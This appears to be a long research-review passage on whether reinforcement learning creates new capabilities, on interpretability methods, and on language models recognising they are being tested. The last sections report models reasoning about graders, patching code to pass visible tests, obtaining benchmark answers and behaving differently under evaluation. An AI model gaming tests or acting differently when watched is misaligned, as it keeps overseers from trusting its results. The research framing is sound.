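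The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these 100 test puzzles at pass@128 (128 attempts per puzzle), so it failed at least 12,800 times. If the puzzles were equally hard, its chance of success per attempt was almost certainly below 1 in 4,000.

Ordinary training, with a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test case and 0 otherwise, made no progress because every attempt earned 0. Sun and colleagues got past this by changing the reward partway through:

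1. At first, the reward was the fraction of test cases that a program passed. A program that passed six out of ten earned 0.6, so some attempts now scored better than others. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, when the model still almost never wrote a program that passed every test.
2. The team then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded. Success then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

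A success rate below 1% was enough because each step included 768 attempts. Even at 0.1%, about half the steps would contain a success to learn from. The partial credit had moved the model from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding.

After training, the model solved 100% of the test puzzles, but these were new examples from the family it had trained on. In separate experiments on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar features but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. The starting model also wasn't a pure base model, since it had already learned to follow instructions. Sun and colleagues say that on easier tasks, or with a weaker training setup, reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills.

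Worked solutions can also help a model with problems it never solves. Cai and colleagues sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed and picked 20 near the limits of its ability, ten of which it had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They trained the model on another model's solutions to these problems, then returned to ordinary scored training on a wider set. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points above the base models'. Yue and colleagues also found that learning from a stronger model's answers can expand what a model can solve. But in both cases the new information came from another model, so these results don't show what training on scores alone can create.

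### How reliable steps add up

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that training can produce a new capability without teaching the model any new steps. A model that gets each of five steps right with probability 0.6 solves the whole problem about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). If training raises that probability to 0.9, the model solves the problem about 59% of the time.

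With five steps, the base model would still succeed within a few attempts. The effect is much greater in longer problems:

| Steps | Solved at 0.6 per step | Solved at 0.9 per step | Attempts for an even chance of one success at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 59% | 9 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 115 |
| 20 | 0.004% | 12% | 19,000 |
| 40 | 0.0000001% | 1.5% | 520 million |

Each step improves by the same amount in every row, but a tester would call the result an improvement on the five-step task and a new capability on the 40-step task. Coding tasks that allow up to 200 turns are long enough for this effect to matter, although real mistakes aren't independent and an agent can often notice and correct them.

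Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four invented systems of algebra. They trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. The models' success rate on a whole chain correlated with the product of their success rates on its steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

They also found that some skills got worse, including some single operations. Training maximises the average reward, so it can weaken a skill that few scenarios need if this improves performance on the rest. A developer who tests only the trained model may therefore miss something that the base model could do.

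### Changes inside the network

If training creates a new capability, it might show up as new internal activity. In 2026, two teams looked for such activity with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into thousands of simpler "features". Many of these features respond to a recognisable kind of text.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked such features through 58 steps of scored training in mathematics. Thirteen had almost no association with reasoning at the start but a clear one by the end. The study concludes that training built these features rather than amplifying existing ones.

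The evidence for this is weaker than it seems. The researchers fitted their tool to the final model, and the earliest version they tracked had already been through two steps of training, so they didn't check whether the features were present in the base model. Of the four features they describe in detail, one responds to the phrase that introduces a final answer, one to the opening of a plan, one to "we can write" before an equation, and one to words like "test" and "using". All of these are common in mathematical writing, so the features may reflect new writing habits more than new mathematical ability.

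Du and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting one set of features to the base model and all the later versions together. The features that grew most responded to arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and the formatting of equations. Strengthening these features in the base model reproduced most of the improvement in score, largely because the model started to put its answers in the required markers.

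They also found a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them cut its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, but adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. The features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded in the base model. This resembles the AIME experiment, where the base model could carry out the steps but needed help choosing them. In both cases, the base model already had the parts of the capability but didn't use them consistently.

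### How many attempts make a capability latent

A non-zero chance of success isn't enough to make a capability latent. A typist who hits the keys of a 50-key keyboard at random has about a 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ chance of typing a particular proof of 1,000 characters, so with enough attempts the typist would eventually produce it. If any non-zero chance were enough, every proof would be latent in the typist. The random network that became TD-Gammon would already have been a latent backgammon expert, and training could never create a capability.

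Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They answer that their base models succeed within realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. "Latent" therefore has to mean latent within some number of attempts, with a particular prompt and method of sampling. The choice of number makes a large difference:

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved within 128 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
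|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues instead call a model incapable of solving a problem if its chance per attempt is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest chance at which 128 failures in a row would still be plausible. By this rule, a model with a 1% chance per attempt is incapable, although it would usually succeed at least once in 128 attempts. In their example, training raises the chance of getting each of five steps right from 0.3 to 0.7, and the chance of solving the whole problem from 0.24% to 17%, which they count as a new capability. But the untrained model would solve the problem within 1,000 attempts 91% of the time, so by the standard of Yue and colleagues the capability was already latent.

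Here the two sides disagree only about words. They would expect the same number of successes from the same model, before and after training.

The two views differ on the facts when the starting model can't solve a problem in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found no sign that the training they examined made such problems solvable, but Sun and colleagues made an entire family of them solvable. Both findings can be right, because Yue's team studied ordinary rewards on familiar kinds of problems, while Sun's team used partial credit on puzzles in an unfamiliar language. Yue and colleagues don't claim that reinforcement learning can never create new abilities, and they suggest better methods, including training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns.

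Developers now use that kind of training for agents. None of these experiments measured how often it makes a previously unreachable task solvable, so it remains disputed whether such training creates capabilities or brings out existing ones.

The answer also affects how much a developer can learn from testing before training. Sixty-four attempts were enough to reveal the base model's ability on all 29 school problems. More than 12,000 attempts revealed no ability on Manufactoria, but the fraction of test cases passed, which Sun and colleagues used as a reward, would have shown that the model could do parts of the task. Similarly, half a billion attempts at a 40-step task would be impractical, but measuring success on each step takes only a few hundred. These measurements require the developer to know what the task is and how it divides into steps, and a developer who has not anticipated a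 capability does not know this.

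## What interpretability can show about what a system has learned

A developer can't test for a capability nobody has thought of, but if a network has learned it, something inside the network must produce it. Interpretability research examines the internal activity of trained networks, as well as their behaviour, to find out what they have learned. It has produced convincing results for particular abilities, mostly where researchers already had a good idea of what to look for.

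### Four meanings of "understanding"

People who say they understand a trained system may mean that they know how it was trained, can predict what it will do, know how it works inside, or could teach its method to someone else.

Tesauro knew TD-Gammon's training procedure completely, but neither the procedure nor a printout of every parameter would have explained why the network rated splitting above slotting. The program's analysis showed top players which opening move to play, but not how the network evaluated a position.

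A person can have any one of these kinds of understanding without the others. For example, someone who has studied thousands of AlphaZero's games may be able to guess many of its moves while knowing nothing about neural networks.

Designers usually know a system's training procedure in full. They can predict its behaviour in situations similar to those they have tested, but they typically understand only parts of its internal mechanism. The interpretability gap is the difference between what a system has learned and what people can read from its internals. Sisask and colleagues wrote the reward for their simulated cars, but they can't explain why the cars learned to drive around red lights when Gigaflow's apparently didn't.

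### An agent without a planner

The most complete attempt to close this gap for an agent trained on scored scenarios uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The study's version has an 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and four targets. Looking ahead helps because the player can't pull boxes, so one pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable.

Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced this type of agent in 2019. The agent is model-free, so it has no built-in component for simulating the puzzle or searching through possible moves. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for each square of the board, and the network updates these numbers three times before every move. The agent trained on 250 million moves.

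Agents of this type play Sokoban very well, and they solve more puzzles if they have to stand still for a few moves first, which gives the network extra time to compute. This looks like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for evidence of the three things they define as planning: forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and choosing actions accordingly.

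### Reading future moves with probes

The researchers guessed that a planning agent would store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so they can't be known until the game is over.

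To look for these facts, the team trained probes, small classifiers that read a chosen piece of information from a network's activity. Each probe took the 32 numbers for one square and classified the square as one of the five values. It had only 32 × 5 = 160 adjustable weights, so it couldn't do much calculation of its own. The team trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

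The agent never touches many of the squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would often be right. The team therefore used a score that gives each of the five answers equal weight. Probes that read the agent's activity did far better than similar probes that read the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input greatly helped the probes that read the board but hardly helped those that read the agent's activity. The agent evidently stores its information about a square at the corresponding location in its activity.

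The comparison with the board makes it unlikely that the probes were working out the future by themselves. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information, since even the untrained networks in the slot-machine experiments contained readable information.

### Watching a plan form

Bush and colleagues next drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board for each update of the network. The arrows tended to form routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow at once.

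Some plans also changed in ways that suggest the agent was evaluating them. In one puzzle, the arrows first showed a box moving down a corridor by the shortest route. This would have failed because the box would have blocked the corridor and the agent could not have got past it. After a few more updates, the arrows showed a longer route that worked.

These are selected examples from puzzles that the team designed to make plans easy to see. In a broader test, the team forced the agent to stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games. This gave the network 15 extra updates, and the probes' predictions of the agent's later moves improved over those updates. An agent that looked up a stored response to each position wouldn't need the extra time. The improvement shows only that the arrows matched the agent's later moves better, not that the plans became better.

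The researchers could also identify when planning began during training. They examined copies of the agent saved every million moves during the first 50 million. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from extra time to think.

All this could still be a by-product. A network might compute a plan in one place and choose its moves in another, and the plan and the moves would usually agree because both depend on the same board.

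### Changing the plan

To rule out that the plan was a by-product with no effect on behavior, the team edited it and watched what the agent did. Adding a probe's 32 weights for "never" to the network's 32 numbers for a square makes the network represent that square as one the agent won't use.

The researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They wrote "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. In one set of puzzles the routes were for the agent, and in the other they were for a box. For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random patterns of similar strength.

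| Edited layer | Agent's path, probe pattern | Agent's path, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns often worked too, apparently because just disturbing the network along the short route can be enough to send the agent the other way. The evidence is therefore the difference between the columns, which is large for the agent's path at every layer but modest for the box's route at the first layer. Each set contained only 25 different puzzles, which the team rotated and reflected to make 200, so the percentages are less precise than they would be with 200 different puzzles.

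Even so, the edits show that the plan influences what the agent does. This goes beyond the world-model theorem, which proves only that a capable enough agent encodes predictions, not that it uses them. The edited agents still solved the puzzles, and in the team's examples the rest of the decoded plan changed to fit the new route, so the edits did more than force a single move.

The planning was emergent, but researchers had anticipated it. Guez and colleagues had titled their 2019 paper *An investigation of model-free planning*, so Bush's team knew which ability to look for. Sokoban also made the search easier, because a plan can be drawn as arrows on the puzzle's grid, and the network's memory has the same layout. The team found further evidence of planning in a different type of network and early signs of it in a simple version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether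 an ordinary agent learns to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero that were new to people and teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. Such positions are likely to involve something AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it rejected. They then looked for a small set of weights on the network's activity that scored the chosen line at least as high as the rejected ones at each step. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed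 the comparison.) If one idea explains why AlphaZero chose the line, the weighted score should track that idea.

When tested on ideas people had already labelled, the basic method's weights gave the right ordering on new positions 99% of the time for ideas about which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes, and 76% for quantities that the chess program Stockfish calculates.

To test whether each candidate idea could be taught, the team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the idea, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves more often in new positions. An idea passed only if this training produced more improvement than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. A second test eliminated 27.1% of the rest because the team could reconstruct them just as well from the network's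 activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both tests.

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four ideas, with four puzzles per idea at each stage. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results are anonymous, and the percentages in the study correspond to these scores:

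| Player | Before studying AlphaZero's calculations | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. One idea they studied involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, while AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it provoked a pawn advance and then retreated it. The advance exposed Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before studying it and two of four afterwards.

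The grandmaster apparently didn't learn another idea, favouring space and active pieces over material. They found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

All four players improved, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player gained only one puzzle. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. More importantly, the student network studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but no grandmaster did. The players may therefore have learned to expect AlphaZero's general style or become used to the format. The study is encouraging evidence that people can learn from what a network has learned, but it doesn't establish that the players learned the particular ideas the researchers had extracted. The grandmasters also learned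 from examples, so nobody had to put those ideas into words.

### Words that a language model doesn't write

It is much harder to know what to look for in a language model than in a system that plays Sokoban or chess, because Sokoban plans fit on a grid and chess ideas lead to moves, while a language model can work on almost any subject. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a method that needs no list of concepts in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It published a companion article for general readers, *A global workspace in language models*, in July 2026.

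A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, h, for every token. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in h at one layer would change the numbers after the last layer, for the same token and later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 pieces of text:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Apart from a normalising step, they then calculate W × J × h. W is the model's final operation, which turns the last layer's numbers into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the current activity tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to mention something from what the model is about to say.

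For example, to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal. The word "spider" appeared on the list in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model was evidently using the intermediate step to work out the answer. If the pattern for "spider" had contained some of the pattern for "8", so that swapping one also swapped the other, both swaps should have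 taken effect in the same layers.

The method also revealed a simple form of planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model was going to end the next line with "coming fight", and "fight" was on the list before the model had written any of that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had influenced the word before it. As in Sokoban, changing a prediction about the end changed the steps leading to it.

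### What the lens leaves out

The words the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Some of the remaining activity is useful computation that the lens doesn't show.

The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The model used information about the language in both tasks, but changing the pattern visible through the lens affected only the first.

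In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its own lines in about the right place, which required keeping track of how many characters it had written. Yet no numbers appeared on the list. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and altering them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same alteration did not change where the model broke its lines.

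So the model may have information about concepts missing from the list, and it may not be using the listed ones for the task at hand. This limitation is particularly serious for predictive abilities that arise as by-products of training, because they may work more like line-breaking than like answering a question.

The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Number swaps worked especially badly, either because the model handles small numbers in some other way or because the lens has the wrong patterns for them.

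### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than analysing their internal activity. A sound written solution is good evidence of ability, whatever happened inside the model to produce it. Yue and colleagues used written reasoning to check that base models hadn't solved hard problems by luck.

The text is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer or what else it was computing. Opus 4.5 answered (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 correctly without writing any intermediate steps, but the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. In another test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. As it copied, "nine" and then "seven" appeared on the lens's list, but the copied sentence contained no trace of the calculation.

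These calculations show that a developer can't assume a model did only the calculations it wrote down. But they are short, so they aren't evidence that a model could carry out a long project without writing anything down.

### What researchers don't look for

A probe can find only what its maker trained it to find. Bush's team probed for arrows because they already had an idea of what a Sokoban plan would look like. To find box surfing in the hide-and-seek players, someone would have had to train a probe for riding on boxes, and anyone who had thought of that could have tested for it directly.

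Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this problem because they find features without needing labels. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features depend on the text used to find them. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found with chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Such a tool is least reliable in situations unlike those its makers studied, which is where something unanticipated is most likely to occur.

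A feature that researchers find can have more than one explanation. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons activates whenever the model chooses a masculine word. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. No example from the training text can distinguish these explanations, so researchers need sentences about female doctors and men with other jobs. They would know to write such sentences only if they had already thought of both explanations.

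### Automated interpreters

A large network has far more components than people can examine by hand, so researchers have started to use language models as interpreters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built with Claude Opus 4.1. It studied the attention heads and other components that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for six simple tasks, such as naming the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary where John gives somebody a drink. For each component, the system proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote a description. A second language model compared these descriptions with human researchers' published ones.

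The system seemed competitive with human experts, but a simpler version that received one fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments did about as well. When the team then asked Claude what it knew about the John and Mary task, without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual attention heads and what each does, because it had memorised a published analysis. Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, although one from the simpler version used the original paper's term "name mover" for a head.

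The system used the experimental results to some extent, rather than relying only on memory. When the team mixed those results with randomly shuffled ones, performance held up until the shuffled part exceeded about 70% and then fell sharply. Its score is still weak evidence of how well it would interpret a mechanism that nobody has described, as it would need to do for unanticipated capabilities.

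The published answers weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. They propose a test that needs no published answer, which is to exchange the parameters of two heads. If the heads do the same job, the model's output should hardly change. The experts' groups of heads scored higher than random groups, but only 0.02 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1.

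### Judging an interpretation by its predictions

Lee and colleagues propose stricter standards. An interpretation should make claims that an experiment could disprove, other researchers should be able to reproduce it, and it should predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet. In particular, it should let researchers work out which situations will make a model fail, then test the model in those situations before release.

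The Tartu cars show how this could work. Suppose a researcher examined the network and concluded that the cars stop for red lights. That would fit almost everything they do at junctions. Another researcher might conclude that the cars avoid touching a coloured line. This researcher would make the same predictions at most junctions, but would also predict that a car might drive around the line if the oncoming lane were clear. A single test at such a junction would favour one interpretation over the other, and would reveal the loophole before anyone happened to see a car use it.

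Bush's team predicted only that their edits would redirect the agent, and they were usually right. A harder test would be to use the decoded plans to predict which puzzles the agent will fail to solve when nothing is edited.

Anthropic's researchers came closer to predicting something new about ordinary behaviour. If a model's silent reasoning depends on representations of things it might say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, where they hadn't trained it to act differently, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. The prediction succeeded, but it concerned a change the researchers had set out to make. To predict a capability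 that nobody intended training to produce, they would have to notice an unfamiliar mechanism and work out what it could do.

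## When a system learns to recognise its tests

Every training scenario ends in a score, so a system can benefit from predicting how the scoring works as well as what will happen in the scenario. Some language models now write out guesses about what the grader will check and whether anyone is watching. They also often recognise that they are in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers had anticipated this ability in general terms, since Berglund and colleagues published a paper on measuring "situational awareness" in language models in 2023. Evaluation awareness still grew in at least one OpenAI model during training aimed at other abilities.

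### Why guessing the grader can pay

The meta-learning argument applies to graders as well as to coins and slot machines. Suppose a coding model trains on two equally common kinds of task. In one, the grader runs only the tests the model can see. In the other, it also runs hidden tests. A quick patch always passes the visible tests and always fails the hidden ones. A proper repair passes both, but the model completes such a repair only 70% of the time.

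| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always patches | 0.50 |
| Always repairs | 0.70 |
| Patches if there are no hidden tests, otherwise repairs | 0.85 |

The best policy requires the model to tell the graders apart. If the model can identify the grader from file names or the wording of the task, training will reinforce using those cues, even if nobody intended it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists signs that can reveal a scenario is artificial, including inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. More capable models are better at spotting these signs, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

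### The rise during o3's training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. To trace the origin of these remarks, the researchers examined copies of the model from an experimental stage of training that used capability tasks and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of attempts with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage, although the training included no alignment scenarios. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero, so the model wasn't calling everything an alignment test.

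Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, describe a broader change in the same model. Its "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story, increased on both alignment and capability tests. In one scenario, metagaming rose steadily while the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also increasingly searched its surroundings for a grader it assumed was there.

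Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one test, the researchers told it that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and this reasoning increased significantly over training. They saw no such increase when they told it that scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment.

These results show that awareness grew during scored training, but not that it grew because it earned reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya hypothesise that metagaming is broadly useful for getting high reward, which would explain the rise.

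Scored training isn't the only source of test awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined successive versions of the open model Olmo 3. The base model's internal activity already distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones to some extent. Training on example answers strengthened the distinction, and later stages changed it little. The paper also cites Bharadwaj and Kirk, who found that written remarks about being tested were negligible in the base model, rose with training on example answers, fell during training on preferences and rose again during scored training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that awareness also grew in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the training that followed the base model.

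A system's interest in its grader can have consequences outside the test. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on the company Hugging Face seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to know how their evaluation's grader worked.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use, as Needham and colleagues (2025) did. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, reports their results as about 0.83 for leading models and 0.92 as an upper bound for people. The models could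 therefore tell the transcripts apart fairly well when asked, but this doesn't show how often they would notice a test unprompted.

A model's written reasoning can show that it recognises a test, but the measured rate depends heavily on how researchers score it. Heidari and colleagues used another language model as a judge. When the judge rated awareness from 0 to 3, and was told to choose the lower category if unsure, about 3–6% of the outputs from the later versions of Olmo 3 scored above zero. When it rated awareness from 0 to 100, 57–67% did. The team's main conclusions held on both scales, but a percentage for stated awareness means little without the judge's instructions.

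Searching for keywords doesn't solve the problem. During o3's training, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight outside the story, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this.

Models also sometimes say they are being tested when they are not. OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar cases from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. A model that wrote this every time would score 100% on the tests without being able to tell them from real work.

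### Probing for awareness

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers also use probes. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In six open models, the probe separated real user requests from questions in an honesty test, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probe's score for a prompt poorly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a random pattern predicted this just as well.

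A probe may also be detecting what tests look like. Devbunova trained one in the usual way, on exam questions and ordinary chat requests, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. She then had a language model rewrite real requests as exam questions and tested the probe on the rewritten versions.

| Prompts | Usual probe calls them tests | Probe trained on all four kinds calls them tests |
|---|---|---|
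| Exam questions from tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompts from a test | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests | 0% | 0% |
| Real requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise exam format. The second probe did much better, and Devbunova concludes that a model's activity can contain information about a prompt's purpose as well as its format. That conclusion is less certain than the table suggests, because the second probe was trained on examples from all four sources and might have learned to recognise them instead.

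Earlier work had checked for some shortcuts. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), a probe reached an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. Neither check would catch a probe that relied on the layout of a multiple-choice question.

Anthropic now combines internal evidence with a judge's ratings. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treats the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". The figures from the system card (the report that a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 appear in a post by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

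| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

This measure combines recognising a test with acting on it, and cheema objects that the card includes little or nothing about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The true rates could also be higher. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect.

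### Recognising, acting and misleading

Someone who drives more carefully during a driving test has recognised the test and changed their behaviour, but isn't trying to deceive the examiner. People discussing language models often conflate recognising a test, behaving differently because of it, and trying to deceive the evaluator, although each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
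|---|---|---|
| The model recognises tests | It distinguishes tests from real tasks that look similar, with few false alarms | It writes "this is a test" during a test |
| Recognition changes its behaviour | Its behaviour changes when researchers raise or lower its awareness and keep the task the same | It behaves differently in tests and in real use, where the tasks also differ |
| It intends to mislead | The change would help it achieve some outcome, depends on that incentive, and isn't due to confusion | It behaves better, or worse, when it recognises a test |

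### Obvious fakes

A sceptic can argue that models are only recognising tests that anyone would recognise. In one suite of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame somebody for financial crimes. The model wrote that it was being tested so often that Anthropic chose not to report the full results (quoted in Willison, 2025). Recognising such a scenario as a test takes little insight into how developers work.

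Heidari and colleagues describe a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult search problems. In two cases, after ordinary searching had failed, the model concluded that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one and obtained the answers. It tried something similar 16 more times. These cases are rare, but in them the model used specific knowledge of published tests to get a better score.

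Even if a model notices only obvious fakes, its test results can still be misleading. A developer wants to know what the model would do with a real opportunity for blackmail, and the test doesn't show this if the model treats the scenario as fiction.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Another sceptical argument is that models may mention tests without acting on the thought. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added remarks about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed such remarks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises their results as showing at most small effects on the models' answers.

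Other experiments found larger effects. In the 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom found that stating that it was being tested made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refuse more requests on a safety test. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal activity instead of their text. This significantly changed safety-related behaviour, but the effects differed between models.

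Editing the text changes only a model's stated awareness of being tested, so a small effect doesn't rule out a larger one from unstated awareness. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how developers design evaluations. The models then scored better on safety tests without writing anything about being tested.

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions. Most other results changed little. This could mean that Opus 4.6 behaves worse when it thinks a situation is real. But Anthropic also offers an innocent explanation, in a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may spot misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. If so, it would run the same check on a suspicious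 request from a real user, and suppressing the patterns would remove a useful safeguard.
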